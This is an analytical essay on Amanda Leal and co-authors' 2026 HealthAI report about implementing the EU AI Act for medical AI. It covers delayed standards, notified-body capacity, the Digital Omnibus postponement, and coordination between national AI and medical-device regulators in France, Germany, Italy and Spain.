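# Amanda Leal on implementing the EU AI Act and the role of the AI Office

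## Amanda Leal's work and how the AI Act divides responsibility

Amanda Leal is a lawyer and political scientist who works as an AI governance and policy specialist at HealthAI, a Geneva organisation that works with national governments on responsible AI in health. She studied law in Brazil and political science in Montreal. Her fullest published analysis of European law concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start to apply in stages over several years. They rely on technical standards, independent assessors and national authorities that others still had to put in place. Leal, Kohan and Yap (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness*, argue that these are arriving later than the obligations that depend on them.

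Leal and her co-authors write about health and what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, and they discuss the AI Office chiefly as a body that could help countries coordinate. The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which the European Commission supervises through the AI Office. Other writers debate the Office's powers to police the developers of these models.

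### Career

Leal earned her law degree at the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul, according to *Amanda Leal*, a biography that a university research chair on democracy last updated in August 2024. *Amanda Leal*, her profile on the OECD's AI policy website, adds that she qualified with the Brazilian bar, gave legal advice to public institutions and non-profit organisations in Brazil, and worked for education-technology companies in Latin America. She then took a master's degree in political science at the Université de Montréal. Her research interests at that stage were disinformation, digital literacy, and the effect of social media on voting.

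Leal moved into AI policy at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, where she managed projects and did research. In March 2023, Mila and UNESCO published an 18-chapter book, and AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023) lists her as a co-author of two chapters. She wrote one, on ethics and fairness in the AI industry, with Golnoosh Farnadi and Rebecca Salganik. Her co-authors on the other, about AI for socially beneficial purposes, include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She also helped organise a session on the book's themes at the United Nations' 2022 Internet Governance Forum.

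She went from Mila to The Future Society, a non-profit organisation for AI governance. In October 2023 the OECD's website published her article on that year's Athens Roundtable, a recurring conference on AI and the rule of law. GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023) reported that the fifth edition met at George Washington University a few weeks later. Her article predates the EU's adoption of the AI Act, so it is background to her work rather than part of her analysis of the law.

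### The May 2026 report

HealthAI launched the report, subtitled "Translating the EU AI Act into Action", alongside the World Health Assembly and named Leal as lead author in its announcement, *Turning the EU AI Act into action for health across Europe*. Her co-authors are Paula Eugenia Kohan, a lawyer and consultant at CLIAS, a Latin American centre for AI and health, and Peiling Yap, HealthAI's chief scientist. Leal said in the announcement that they had concentrated on "institutional coordination and enforcement capacity". About a quarter of the report reviews the EU's plans for AI investment, health data and simpler rules. The longest part covers how France, Germany, Italy and Spain are preparing to apply the Act, and the report ends with five recommendations.

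The evidence comes mainly from documents published by April 2026: laws, Commission strategies, regulatory guidance, position papers, OECD studies, legal analyses and news coverage. To check and add to these findings, the authors held 20 off-the-record consultations with national and EU officials, academics, civil society groups and companies. The consultations were semi-structured, meaning they followed a prepared list of topics but could depart from it. The authors also drew on a panel at the 2025 European Health Forum Gastein, a health-policy conference, and a roundtable of 25 people that the think tank Friends of Europe held in November 2025. The roundtable followed the Chatham House rule, which let participants use what they heard but not attribute it.

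This is a sensible way to find out where a law's implementation is being held up. Readers can check public records to see whether a country has designated an authority, and practitioners can point to problems that nobody has written down yet. But the design cannot measure how widespread or serious those problems are. Leal and colleagues report that some stakeholders want to fold the AI rules into medical device law and that others doubt the idea, but readers can't tell whether "some" means three people or fifteen, or whether they worked for manufacturers or patients' groups. Leal and colleagues also did not estimate how much late standards cost a company, or how many products reached patients late because of them. They describe their country analysis as "illustrative rather than exhaustive", and the four countries are the EU's largest economies, so the findings may not hold for the other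 23 members. They suggest that the same problems will probably recur in other high-risk fields, which is plausible, but they studied only health.

Roche and Philips paid for the work. Roche sells medicines and diagnostic tests, and Philips sells scanners and other hospital equipment, so both firms have a direct stake in how Europe regulates medical products that contain AI. The acknowledgements list four people who critically reviewed the text: Roche's director of health policy and external affairs, Philips's director of government and public affairs, HealthAI's chief executive, and one independent expert. HealthAI says it keeps full editorial independence from its funders.

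Nothing in the report indicates that the funders changed a finding, and the report includes both civil society's objections to looser rules and the industry's case for them. The funders' interest matters more for the report's advice than for facts such as whether Germany's parliament had passed its implementing law. The advice to make payment for approved AI products a priority, and to consider further merging of the AI and device rules, is a matter of judgement, and manufacturers stand to gain from both recommendations.

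### Who supervises what

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. An AI system is software, or a machine running it, that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini models, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems.

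The obligations for AI systems rise with the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, distinguishes four levels. Practices such as social scoring are banned. High-risk systems are allowed but face the strictest requirements, on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some lower-risk systems must meet transparency rules, and the many uses with little or no risk carry few or no duties.

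An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging creditworthiness. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. A system is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. In health, the most important of these laws is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which treats software as a medical device when the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Leal and colleagues explain that most AI software of this kind falls into MDR class IIa or higher, which requires outside assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk rules also apply. Emergency triage tools can instead qualify as high-risk under Annex III.

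To see how the AI Act divides responsibility, suppose a company uses another firm's general-purpose model to build a program that looks for tumours in scans, then sells the program to hospitals.

The firm that supplies the model answers to the Commission and can show that it meets its obligations by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

The company that sells the program must show, through a conformity assessment, that its high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The easiest way is to follow harmonised standards. These European technical standards give a presumption of conformity, which means that a product that meets the standard is treated as meeting the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The Code of Practice gives model providers no such presumption. Where no harmonised standard exists yet, the company has to work out for itself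 what "appropriate" accuracy, for example, means and then persuade an assessor.

That assessor is a notified body, an organisation independent of the company. A national notifying authority checks the competence of such organisations, then designates and monitors them, but does not assess products itself. Under Annex III, by contrast, only biometric systems currently need a notified body, so a shortage of assessors would hurt makers of medical AI far more than makers of recruitment software.

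Once the program is on sale, responsibility passes to a market surveillance authority, which is also national. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, this authority can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to it. Because the program is also a medical device, the country's device regulator supervises it too, under the MDR. Oversight of one product by both an AI authority and a sector regulator is called dual supervision, and much of Leal's concern about enforcement is whether the two will work together.

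In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls the arrangement a hybrid. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, with advice from EU-level bodies, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. He contrasts this with EU data protection law, where national authorities in principle handle all enforcement but must cooperate on cross-border cases. Three other bodies only advise: an AI Board with one representative per country, a scientific panel, and a forum of companies, academics and civil society. Marcelin also reports that researchers still see the Act as mainly decentralised, with a risk of uneven enforcement across the EU.

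The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since put the Office in charge of some AI systems too, mainly those from the same corporate group as the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms. The change does not cover systems under Annex I product law, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, so AI medical devices stay with national authorities.

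### The calendar of 2024

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, with earlier dates for some chapters and a later one for AI in regulated products. The table combines the original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the staged list in *Application of the AI Act* by BIPT, the Belgian communications regulator.

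| Date in the 2024 law | What was to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices apply, with definitions and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose models apply; countries designate their authorities and adopt penalties; rules on notified bodies apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules apply, including those for high-risk uses in Annex III; enforcement begins at national and EU level |
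| 2 August 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The order makes sense on paper. National authorities were to be in place a year before the first high-risk obligations and two years before those for medical devices, which would have left time to designate notified bodies and for those bodies to examine products. The plan also gave model providers a year in which the rules bound them but the Commission could not fine them. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* excludes Article 101, which covers fines for those providers, from the August 2025 start.

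The weakness of a fixed date is that it binds companies even if the institutions are not ready, and only new legislation can postpone it. The European Parliament and Council passed such legislation in July 2026, moving the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Changing the rules and applying them

Leal and colleagues wrote while those amendments were still being negotiated, and they distinguish simplifying the rules from implementing them. To simplify the rules, the Commission proposes changes to the text, which the Parliament and the Council negotiate and adopt. Member States have most of the control over implementation. Each government chooses its authorities and fits them into its own administrative structure, so a country can fall behind in implementing a law that its own ministers helped to pass.

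Their example is the notified bodies. Legislators could merge the AI and medical device assessments into one procedure, which manufacturers might well welcome, but the same notified bodies would still have to carry it out, and amending the law would not by itself give them more qualified staff. The authors therefore hold that implementation will decide whether the Act delivers innovation, safety and protection of rights, however the argument over simplification ends.

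The distinction is useful, but the boundary does not run neatly between Brussels and the national capitals. The Commission both proposes amendments and writes the guidelines on how companies should comply. Harmonised standards come from European standardisation organisations, which are neither legislators nor governments. Trouble with implementation can also become a reason to change the rules. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, the passages that set out a law's reasons, cite late standards and late national authorities as grounds for the new dates.

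It also fits only one of the Act's two enforcement systems. For high-risk systems, 27 governments have to build capacity, and Leal is right to ask about designation and coordination. For general-purpose models, the Commission both proposes the law and enforces it. Capacity there depends on the powers and staff of a single institution, so evidence about agencies in Rome or Madrid reveals little about whether the AI Office has enough of either.

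## Whether delay and simplification would make the Act workable

Leal and colleagues' main finding is that the Act's requirements are taking effect before the means of complying with them are available. When they completed their research in April 2026, the deadlines set in 2024 were still law.

Several of their examples come from the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's October 2025 plan for spreading AI through healthcare and other priority sectors. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in the first quarter of 2026, and guidelines on how the AI Act interacts with other EU law in the third quarter or later. A network of expertise to help hospitals test and monitor AI tools was to follow in the last quarter of 2027.

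The longest wait is for health data. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will let developers apply to national access bodies for permission to train and test AI on patient data from across the EU. Its rules on such reuse apply to most types of data from March 2029, and to the rest, including genomic data, from March 2031. Until then, developers must rely on differing national arrangements, private agreements or their own data.

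Some of these gaps hold a company back more than others. A manufacturer cannot lawfully sell class IIa software without a notified body's assessment, so a shortage of assessors can stop a product altogether. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so compliance without them is slower and less certain but still possible. The Data Space matters least, because Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for training data but lets the data come from anywhere. Leal and colleagues accept that the two laws do not directly depend on each other, but worry that nobody has settled whether data obtained through the Data Space will automatically satisfy Article 10.

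### Standards and guidelines since then

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline in a Council of the EU document. The first high-risk duties were due to begin that month, so even standards finished by the new deadline would have left companies no time to use them.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the organisations drafting the standards, decided to publish a standard without a formal vote if the result of its consultation stage, known as the enquiry, is positive. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional measure. Members and stakeholders can still comment on a draft during the enquiry, but if the result is positive, the organisations hold the comments over for the next version. Companies get a usable text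 sooner, but they may build their procedures around a standard that its drafters are already revising.

At least one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, is now in place. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The three-month gap matters because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

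EN 18286 covers a company's procedures for keeping its products compliant, while other standards cover the risks of the products themselves. The drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and of its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May 2026. The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity standard gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

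The classification guidelines were also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the Commission did not publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The draft helps a company decide whether its system is high-risk, but guidance on what to do next is still to come.

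Makers of medical AI received some guidance earlier. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which coordinates device regulation across the member states, and the AI Board explained in a joint document (MDCG 2025-6) that manufacturers can build the AI Act's testing and reporting into their MDR procedures and keep one set of technical documents for both laws. People whom Leal and colleagues consulted still wanted to know how the combined assessment would work in practice.

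### A diagnostic program, step by step

Take a program that helps doctors diagnose a mild skin condition from photographs.

1. The manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, so it is a medical device under the MDR.
2. The MDR's Rule 11, which classifies software largely by the harm a wrong output could cause, places it in class IIa. The manufacturer therefore needs a notified body.
3. The need for outside assessment makes the program high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The MDR class decides the AI Act status, and the AI Act status never changes the MDR class.
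4. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment. The manufacturer does not go through a second, separate procedure.
5. To do this, the notified body needs the competences in Article 31 of the AI Act, including knowledge of AI technology and data science. A body that has spent years assessing implants or infusion pumps may not have them.

Leal and colleagues expect trouble at the last step. Notified bodies already had a backlog of MDR work before the AI Act added to it. The EU had 51 notified bodies for the MDR in October 2025, and Leal and colleagues list 10 in Germany, 11 in Italy, two in France and one in Spain. Not all of the 51 are seeking designation under the AI Act.

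These counts of organisations don't show how many assessors each one employs or how many files it can handle in a year. The national figures also matter less than they seem to, because a manufacturer can apply to a suitable notified body in any member state, so a Spanish company is not limited to Spain's single body. The number of bodies in the whole EU that can assess AI matters more. In November 2025 there were none, according to Hovestadt, a medical technology expert quoted by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals.

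Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* notes that notified bodies took a long time to obtain designation under the MDR, and that building up capacity afterwards can take even longer. Designation also depends on governments. According to MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, many governments had yet to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies in March 2026.

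### The campaign for delay

In July 2025 a group of 50 European business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) lists Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz among their companies, along with Philips, which later helped to fund Leal's report. Their strongest argument was legal certainty. A company that designs a product before the standards exist has to guess what they will require, and pays to redo the work if it guesses wrong. A Pinsent Masons lawyer noted that the signatories did not dispute the need for regulation.

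They wanted the pause to give them time to prepare, but also to leave room for "further simplification of the new rules", and they wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The lack of standards is a good reason to wait for them, but not in itself a reason to weaken the duties they describe.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, as part of a wider package. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* traces the package's aims to the 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who argued that Europe needed faster innovation and lighter regulation to raise productivity. Evidence from digital health gives some support to this concern. Leal and colleagues cite a Commission-funded study in which American investment in digital health was more than three times the EU's between 2019 and 2024, and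 American vendors held 63% of the world market, compared with 28% for European vendors. The study's figures do not establish what caused this gap, and the AI Act cannot explain much of it because almost all of that period came before the Act.

The Commission first proposed that the date on which the rules applied should depend on when the supporting measures were ready. According to Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026), the rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that point, and to medical devices and other Annex I products after twelve months. If the measures were never ready, the rules would still apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products on 2 August 2028. This was the most direct answer to the mismatch that Leal describes, but companies could not have known in which year their duties would begin.

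Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the final dates. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The first high-risk duties would have begun six days later. The final dates are the ones Leal and colleagues had expected in May: December 2027 for Annex III uses such as emergency triage, and August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The delay is 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second, less than the business leaders had sought.

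The table compares the old and new dates for medical devices with the dates for each kind of support.

| Support | Date | Against the old start, 2 August 2027 | Against the new start, 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management standard | October 2026 | 10 months before | 22 months before |
| Cybersecurity standard (forecast) | January 2027 | 7 months before | 19 months before |
| Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law | 1 August 2027 | 1 day before | 12 months before |
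| Network of expertise for hospitals | Late 2027 | 2 to 5 months after | 7 to 10 months before |
| Health Data Space, most data | March 2029 | 19 months after | 7 months after |
| Health Data Space, remaining data | March 2031 | 43 months after | 31 months after |

The postponement would solve most of the timing problem, apart from health data, if the Commission and the standards organisations kept to their dates, but so far they have not. If the final classification guidelines appear at the end of 2026, they will be almost eleven months late. A delay of the same length would bring the guidelines on product law out about a month before manufacturers have to comply. MedTech Europe argued in March that even August 2028 was unrealistic, because manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities were still adjusting to the MDR.

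### What the delay costs

Critics of the delay object that people lose protection in the meantime. De la Serna (2026), in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, notes that the EU has postponed controls on tools that can affect whether someone gets a job, a public benefit, credit or a migration permit, while companies can keep selling them. Leal and colleagues also report that civil society groups fear simplification will weaken consumer protection, product safety and fundamental rights.

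Article 111 strengthens this objection because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes clear that a manufacturer that sells a single unit before 2 August 2028 can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Baker McKenzie suggested that being first to market might become a compliance strategy.

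Some products launched during the extra year will stay outside the high-risk rules even after it ends, for as long as their makers do not significantly change the design. However, developers often revise AI software, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Medical devices also remain subject to the MDR throughout, so a patient would be less exposed than a job applicant whose application is sorted by a program that no product-safety law covers.

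In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticizes the Omnibus from the opposite position to civil society groups. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, so in her view the EU has gained time without fixing the law. Both criticisms can be partly right, because the Omnibus left most of the high-risk requirements in place but let some products escape them for longer.

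### Folding the AI rules into medical device law

Many manufacturers instead asked legislators to put the AI requirements into the MDR, so that a company would follow one law. The Commission proposed a version of this on 16 December 2025, less than a month after the Omnibus. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B.

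The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products. Almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products, and the EU is meant to write equivalent requirements into each product law instead. The case for the move is that device regulators already judge software by its clinical purpose and evidence. A manufacturer would have one rulebook to follow, and two authorities would be less likely to read the same requirement differently.

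In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the non-profit Health Action International argued against the change, warning members of the European Parliament that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". Patients would lose little if the MDR already contained equivalent rules on matters such as bias and human oversight, but if legislators moved the devices first and wrote the rules later, patients would go without those protections in the meantime.

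A dispute over Annex I products delayed agreement on the Omnibus, which had been expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deal of 7 May 2026 moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained German pressure and shows that the association had wanted the same treatment. To guard against a gap for machinery, legislators required the Commission to add AI safety requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. They could attach the same condition to medical devices, which would answer much of Health Action International's objection.

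Medical device makers got a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives at least as much protection as a particular AI Act requirement. It can then limit that requirement, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. This could remove duplication without moving devices out of the Act, but nobody will know how much until the Commission has gone through the requirements.

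### Whether simpler rules would shorten the queue

Leal and colleagues describe the disagreement over the Omnibus without taking a side, and they write that further regulatory integration "should be considered a potential solution". They argue that neither a single assessment nor changes in risk classes would automatically remove the bottleneck at the notified bodies.

The December 2025 proposal would also amend Rule 11 so that more software falls into risk class I, where the manufacturer can usually declare conformity itself. If the skin program moved to class I, it would no longer need a notified body or be high-risk under Article 6(1). The authors acknowledge that this would reduce the regulatory burden.

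The reforms would ease the backlog enough only if they brought the yearly workload, which is the number of products multiplied by the average hours each takes, within the hours that assessors can supply. In an invented example, notified bodies receive 1,000 products a year, averaging 100 hours each, and can supply 80,000 hours. Moving 100 simple products of 50 hours each into class I leaves 95,000 hours of work. If a streamlined assessment then saves a tenth of that, 85,500 hours remain and the queue still grows. Moving 300 such products instead, with the same streamlining, reduces the total to 76,500 hours, which the assessors can manage.

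The word "automatically" is right, but it makes the claim modest, because large enough reforms could clear the queue. Leal and colleagues give no figures for workload or capacity that would show how large the reforms need to be. They do point out that AI is making new medical software faster to write, so manufacturers may submit more of it and add to the workload.

The two reforms also have different drawbacks. Reclassification saves assessors' time because nobody outside the company checks the product before sale. That is reasonable for a harmless program, but much less so for one that doctors rely on. A single assessment keeps the outside check but probably saves less time, since the notified body already examines both sets of requirements in one procedure. It would still need people who understand AI, unless the merged rules had less demanding AI requirements. The notified bodies' associations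 urged the Commission in October 2025 not to let simplification compromise safety, according to IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*. Their members earn fees from assessments, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

The Omnibus tries to increase capacity instead. A body can make one application for designation under both laws, but only where the product law provides for it. Existing MDR bodies can also assess AI systems before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that an authority has already checked them against certain requirements of Article 31. They must apply for designation by late January 2028. According to the recitals, this interim power lasts 18 months, which would end it about six months before the medical device rules apply. The article that grants the power sets a deadline only for applying, so it is unclear what a body could do if it applied on time and was still waiting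 for a decision.

### Explaining how the three laws fit together

Leal and colleagues recommend that the Commission prioritize clarifying how the AI Act, the MDR and the Health Data Space interact. Two Commission departments share the work: DG CNECT leads on the AI Act, and DG SANTE oversees the Data Space and the health side of device regulation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the two work together. Leal and colleagues want blueprints and roadmaps, especially for small health companies, and see the 2025 joint guidance as a format to improve and repeat.

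This advice is easy to follow, and it would help most with the uncertainty stakeholders described about how the combined assessment would run. It would do little to shorten the queue because it would not add trained assessors, although better-prepared applications might take less time to check.

The Omnibus has already made part of the recommendation a legal duty. The guidelines due by 1 August 2027 must explain how manufacturers can avoid duplicating work under the AI Act and the product laws in Section A, including the MDR. The Health Data Space is not one of those laws, so there is still no deadline for telling a developer whether its data will satisfy Article 10.

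## Gaps in national enforcement and how Leal would close them

The AI Act gave countries until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce its rules on AI systems. Leal and colleagues reviewed France, Germany, Italy and Spain in April 2026 and found that only Spain had an AI agency with the power to impose fines.

| Country | AI authority in April 2026 | Medical device regulator | What was missing |
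|---|---|---|---|
| France | None | ANSM, the medicines agency | A law naming the authorities |
| Germany | BNetzA, the federal network regulator, acting without full legal powers | BfArM, the drugs and devices institute | Parliament's approval of the implementing law, known as KI-MIG |
| Italy | ACN, the cybersecurity agency | The health ministry and regional authorities | Decrees giving powers to impose penalties, due by October 2026 |
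| Spain | AESIA, a dedicated AI agency with powers to fine since August 2025 | AEMPS, the medicines agency | A national law on penalties and coordination |

### What has changed since April 2026

In September 2025, the French government published a plan to share enforcement of the AI Act among seventeen existing bodies, led by the data protection, consumer protection and broadcasting authorities. But a bill adapting French law to EU rules no longer included the provisions needed to carry out the plan. Nobody had settled who would supervise high-risk health AI that falls outside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). France has since created an authority called Ariane, but the tasks listed in Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* concern how public institutions use AI, not the products that companies sell.

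Germany has made more progress. The Bundestag debated the bill on 11 June 2026, and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported the next day that it had passed. The law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, and makes BNetzA responsible for market surveillance and handling complaints.

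BNetzA may not have the staff to use these powers. Moraht (2026) reports in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the federal government plans no extra posts in the agency's services and platforms area, although the agency also supervises compliance with several other digital laws. Moraht calls the shortfall against the agency's calculated staffing needs huge.

Italy issued its decree just in time, on 7 October 2026. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026) explains that the decree, which took effect on 23 October, sets up the national system of inspections and penalties. The decree keeps ACN as the general market surveillance authority and AgID, the digital agency, as the notifying authority. Leal and colleagues had noted that both are government bodies, which raises doubts about whether they meet the Act's independence requirement, and the decree does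 not remove those doubts.

Spain's AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). But the AI Act leaves each country to write its own rules on penalties, and ECIJA's *The Government approves the draft Organic Act* (2026) explains that Spain's are in a bill that reached parliament only in June 2026. Members had until 30 June to propose amendments, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), and parliament's researchers were still compiling background papers on the bill in August. Until such a law passes, a company that AESIA fines might argue in court that Spanish law has not yet defined the offence.

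Leal and colleagues cite a 2026 OECD study of AI in health that covers all 27 member states. It found that 15 had at least one agency responsible for approving AI systems, and that monitoring after sale was much less developed. Only two had issued practical guidance on how existing liability rules apply to AI.

These figures show that countries are moving at different speeds, but they are an imperfect measure of readiness for the AI Act. An agency that "approves" AI may be neither a notified body nor a market surveillance authority. The Act also does not regulate liability, which determines who compensates an injured patient. Missing liability guidance could make a hospital reluctant to buy an AI tool, but it would not stop an authority from enforcing the Act.

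### Two authorities and one device

Leal and colleagues call coordination between AI authorities and medical device regulators "the defining challenge for enforcement". A fault in an AI medical device can breach both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. If nobody has decided which authority leads, each can reasonably leave the case to the other, and the gap may go unnoticed until a patient is hurt. Regional government makes coordination harder, because Germany's states keep some market surveillance duties and regions in Italy and Spain run much of the health service. None of the four countries had a concrete procedure for deciding who should handle a complicated case.

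HealthAI stated more broadly in its launch announcement that no country has validated its approach to dual supervision in practice. The evidence covers four countries, and in April 2026 they had no real case to test because the high-risk duties for medical device manufacturers had not begun.

Germany had at least rehearsed part of the process. Hesse's digital ministry, the federal data protection commissioner and BNetzA simulated a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies develop and test AI systems. They used cases from real start-ups and produced a roadmap showing how the AI Act and the MDR interact as a company develops a device. But the project simulated development rather than enforcement, and BfArM was not one of the three partners.

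Recent legislation may also change what the authorities need to coordinate. According to DLA Piper's *Spain government approves the draft organic law* (2026), the Spanish bill would keep AI products under any sector regulator they already have. A draft of the Italian decree, published by Certifico, also assigned products under EU product law to separate sectoral authorities. Leal and colleagues describe a similar approach in the German bill.

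If the device regulator enforces both laws, two agencies are less likely to wait for each other. The greater risk is then that a medicines agency has to judge training data and software logs without the right specialists, and depends on help from an AI authority that is also short of staff. Moraht's evidence suggests that hiring may be at least as urgent as coordination in Germany.

### A fault in an insulin pump

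Leal and colleagues recommend that AI authorities and device regulators practise on hypothetical cases before the high-risk rules for medical devices apply, now in August 2028. They do not set out a case or a format. One suitable device is the smart insulin pump that guidance from Spain's AI sandbox uses to show how the AI Act's requirements apply. The pump sets doses automatically from glucose readings, physiological data, medical history, diet and physical activity. The fault described here is hypothetical.

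Suppose that in late 2028 several people in Spain wake with dangerously low blood sugar. They all exercise in the evening, and the insulin pump they use gives them too much overnight because its training data included few people like them. A recent software update made the error worse. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, and its medical devices regulator, AEMPS, receive the same file. Without consulting the other, each writes down what it would do over the next three days.

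The table follows the division of work that Leal and colleagues describe, in which AESIA supervises compliance with the AI Act and AEMPS supervises the device under the MDR.

| Question | Who would take it |
|---|---|
| Should patients stop using the pump? | AEMPS |
| Must the manufacturer correct or recall it? | AEMPS, if the pump is unsafe under the MDR; AESIA could also require changes under the AI Act |
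| Did the training data represent the people who use it? | AESIA |
| Could a patient or nurse notice a wrong dose and override it? | AESIA for human oversight, AEMPS for safe design |
| Did the update change the pump enough to need a new assessment? | Both, so each might wait for the other |
| Does the pump work less well for one group without seriously injuring anyone? | Possibly neither |

Unequal performance would be the easiest problem to miss. If the pump merely kept evening exercisers' blood sugar less steady than other people's, each case might be too minor for the manufacturer to report under the MDR, so AEMPS would have little reason to investigate. AESIA might not hear about it either, because Article 73 of the AI Act leaves reporting injuries from medical devices to the MDR system and requires separate reports only for breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

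The agencies might also disagree about who leads. AESIA's founding decree, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2023), gives it the AI tasks that Spain must take on as an EU member, especially supervision. The 2026 bill would leave the pump with AEMPS. According to esmartcity.es (2025), an early draft allowed the competent surveillance authority to withdraw an AI system temporarily after a serious incident. That power would help here only if both agencies knew which of them held it.

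AEMPS also runs Spain's only notified body for medical devices, so it could end up investigating a pump that its own assessors had approved.

When the agencies compare their answers, they can see which tasks both have claimed and which neither has, then agree on a lead authority for each. The exercise would cost little and could reveal a gap before it harms anyone. It should include a regional health service, since hospitals would probably notice the pattern first. It would not test whether the agencies could handle twenty such cases at once, and it would achieve little if nobody had the authority to change the procedure afterwards.

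### Different institutions, equivalent results

Leal and colleagues' benchmark for national supervision is "minimal functional uniformity", under which the 27 member states can use different institutions as long as the core processes give equivalent outcomes. These processes include conformity assessment, market surveillance and the division of work between AI authorities and sector regulators.

In the pump case, it would not matter that Spain has a dedicated AI agency while Germany relies on a network regulator, as long as both found the flaw in the training data and required similar corrections. Otherwise, a manufacturer that satisfied one country could face different demands in the other, which would undermine the single market.

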